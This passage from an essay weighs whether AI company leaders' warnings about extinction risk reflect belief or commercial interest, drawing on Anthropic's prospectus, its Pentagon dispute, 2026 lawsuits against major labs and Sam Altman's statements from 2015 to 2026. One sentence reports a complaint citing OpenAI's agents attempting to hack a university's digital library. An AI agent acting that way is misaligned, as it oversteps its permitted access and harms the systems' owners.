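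The rest of the prospectus fits the charge less well. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic plays down the danger in it, mentions existential risk only briefly and tries to sound like a normal company. If fear were mainly a way to raise capital, Anthropic would have little reason to play down the danger to investors. Risk factors take up 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. But a company going public has to disclose its risks, so the length is poor evidence of either marketing or sincerity.

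Mensch also says that warnings lead to rules that shut out smaller competitors. The American laws that Anthropic has supported have revenue thresholds, so they burden Anthropic and probably spare Mistral. A coordinated slowdown, however, could preserve the leaders' advantage, so Mensch's charge is more plausible against Dario Amodei's call for slower development than against Anthropic's support for those laws.

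Dismissing the danger can serve a lab's interests just as well as warning about it. A challenger with few safety staff benefits if legislators think extreme risks are imaginary, and one that sells open weights has another reason to call them imaginary. If motive is enough to discredit a statement, it discredits Mensch's denials as much as Amodei's warnings.

### When caution is expensive

A statement or policy is better evidence of belief when it harms the company's interests. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is the clearest example. In February 2026, President Trump said he had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also labelled the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include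 human extinction* that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the label in September. Anthropic warns investors that customers may delay or cancel purchases because of the dispute.

The refusal shows that Anthropic's leaders will sometimes give up money and political favour for a principle. It is only indirect evidence of what they think about extinction, because surveillance is a different kind of danger.

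Calls for restraint also carry legal risks. In September 2026, a plaintiff accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent company of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Two months later, other plaintiffs sued mostly the same companies for failing to stop AI development.

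### The November 2026 lawsuit

On 12 November four American non-profits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new models. They argue that the companies are breaking California's unfair competition law by endangering public health and interfering with people's use of property such as computer systems (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

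Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites real incidents, including an attempt by OpenAI's agents to hack a university's digital library, but it also relies heavily on the companies' own words. It quotes Amodei's 25% estimate, Musk's comparison of AI to summoning a demon and a Google DeepMind paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". It also cites a warning in an amended prospectus, which Anthropic had filed two days earlier, that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

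These warnings now carry legal risk, because a company whose chief executive has put the chance of disaster at one in four will struggle to argue that nobody could have foreseen harm. Yet the plaintiffs do not seem to have chosen defendants based on their warnings. They sued Meta, quoting a mild sentence in which Mark Zuckerberg acknowledged "many important concerns", but did not sue Safe Superintelligence, although Sutskever has warned of extinction. The defendants are the largest American developers of advanced models, and one whose leader had kept quiet would probably have been sued anyway.

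The lawsuit also does little to show whether most of the quoted remarks were sincere, because the speakers could not have predicted it. Leaders now know that lawyers may use what they say, so their future statements will be better evidence. Musk sounded milder on 1 December than in his earlier warnings, but his tone had varied all year, so this doesn't show that the lawsuit changed what he was willing to say.

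### Sam Altman's statements from 2015 to 2026

Altman's statements can be tested over a longer period because he has discussed catastrophic risk from AI for more than a decade, while OpenAI grew from an idea into one of the leading AI companies. If his interests shape what he says, his statements should change as the company's position changes.

| Date | What Altman said or did | OpenAI's position |
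|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Began in December as a non-profit |
| 2016 | Said he prepared for survival partly because AI might attack people | A small research lab |
| May 2023 | Signed the extinction statement and asked Congress to license the most powerful models | Ahead of its rivals, six months after launching ChatGPT |
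| May 2025 | Told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous | Facing strong competitors, and on record against California's SB 1047 |
| 2026 | Proposed an international body for AI and backed a conditional pause | Endorsed the Illinois safety bill, while a co-founder's political fund fought regulation |

Altman's first warnings are hard to explain as a defence of OpenAI's market position, because he published one in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI began, when he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. But he already saw a business opportunity in AI. That year he said AI would most likely lead to the end of the world and that "in the meantime" there would be great companies. Once he had co-founded OpenAI to develop AI safely, the danger also gave researchers and donors a reason to join him.

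The change between 2023 and 2025 fits the self-interest theory better. Licensing would have been easier for the market leader to handle than for a new competitor. By 2025 OpenAI had more to lose from delays, and Altman opposed compulsory approval. But he could have sincerely changed his mind, for example because several years of releases had gone better than he feared, or because he worried more about China. Each of these explanations would lead to the same testimony, so the reversal alone cannot show which is right.

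Altman's support for a pause doesn't settle the question either, because OpenAI would stop only if its rivals did. The Future of Life Institute points out that such proposals do not define what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. Altman can sincerely support a pause, but he gives up almost nothing by doing so until somebody negotiates these details. OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois bill is somewhat better evidence of concern, because the company will have to pay for the law's audits, though its largest American rivals will too.

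Altman's requests to government have changed more than his basic view that AI could be extremely dangerous has. Outsiders may therefore learn more about a company's interests from the rules its leader asks for than from the leader's stated probability of doom.

Amodei's steadier warnings are evidence against the idea that leaders always adjust what they say to suit their position. But they aren't conclusive, because Anthropic has presented itself as the careful lab from the beginning, and such warnings fit that reputation.

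### Choosing the company first

Beliefs may have their largest effect before a company has any safety practices. Sutskever's lab without products, the Amodeis' focus on safety research and Mensch's open weights all fit the dangers these founders stress, although the business may have shaped some of these views.

If founders choose their companies this way, it is partly misleading to treat belief and commercial position as separate explanations. Suppose a founder's fear of AI leads him to build a closed lab near the frontier, and the lab's strong models make serious testing necessary. Researchers who held commercial position constant would attribute the testing to the lab's position and miss the belief that helped put it there. Commercial position could then be the best predictor of safety practice even if belief was an important cause.

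People who expected AI to become enormously powerful had reason both to fear it and to want to build it. That expectation could explain why the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all warn about catastrophe and run the strongest labs. Strong labs do more testing, so labs with worried leaders would get better safety grades even if worry never made anyone more careful. Eddie Wu of Alibaba has ambitions for AI without publicly warning about catastrophe. But Alibaba trails the leading labs, so we can't infer from its low grade how a frontier lab with an unworried leader would behave.

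Looking only at founders also leaves out the people whose beliefs may have affected their conduct most. Someone who thinks building superintelligence would probably kill everyone has a good reason not to start an AI lab. The worried founders are mostly those who found a reason to build it anyway, such as Musk's argument that he has to race because others will. They are likely to be less cautious than other people who are equally afraid, so a weak link between fear and safety practice among founders doesn't mean fear has little effect on people in general.
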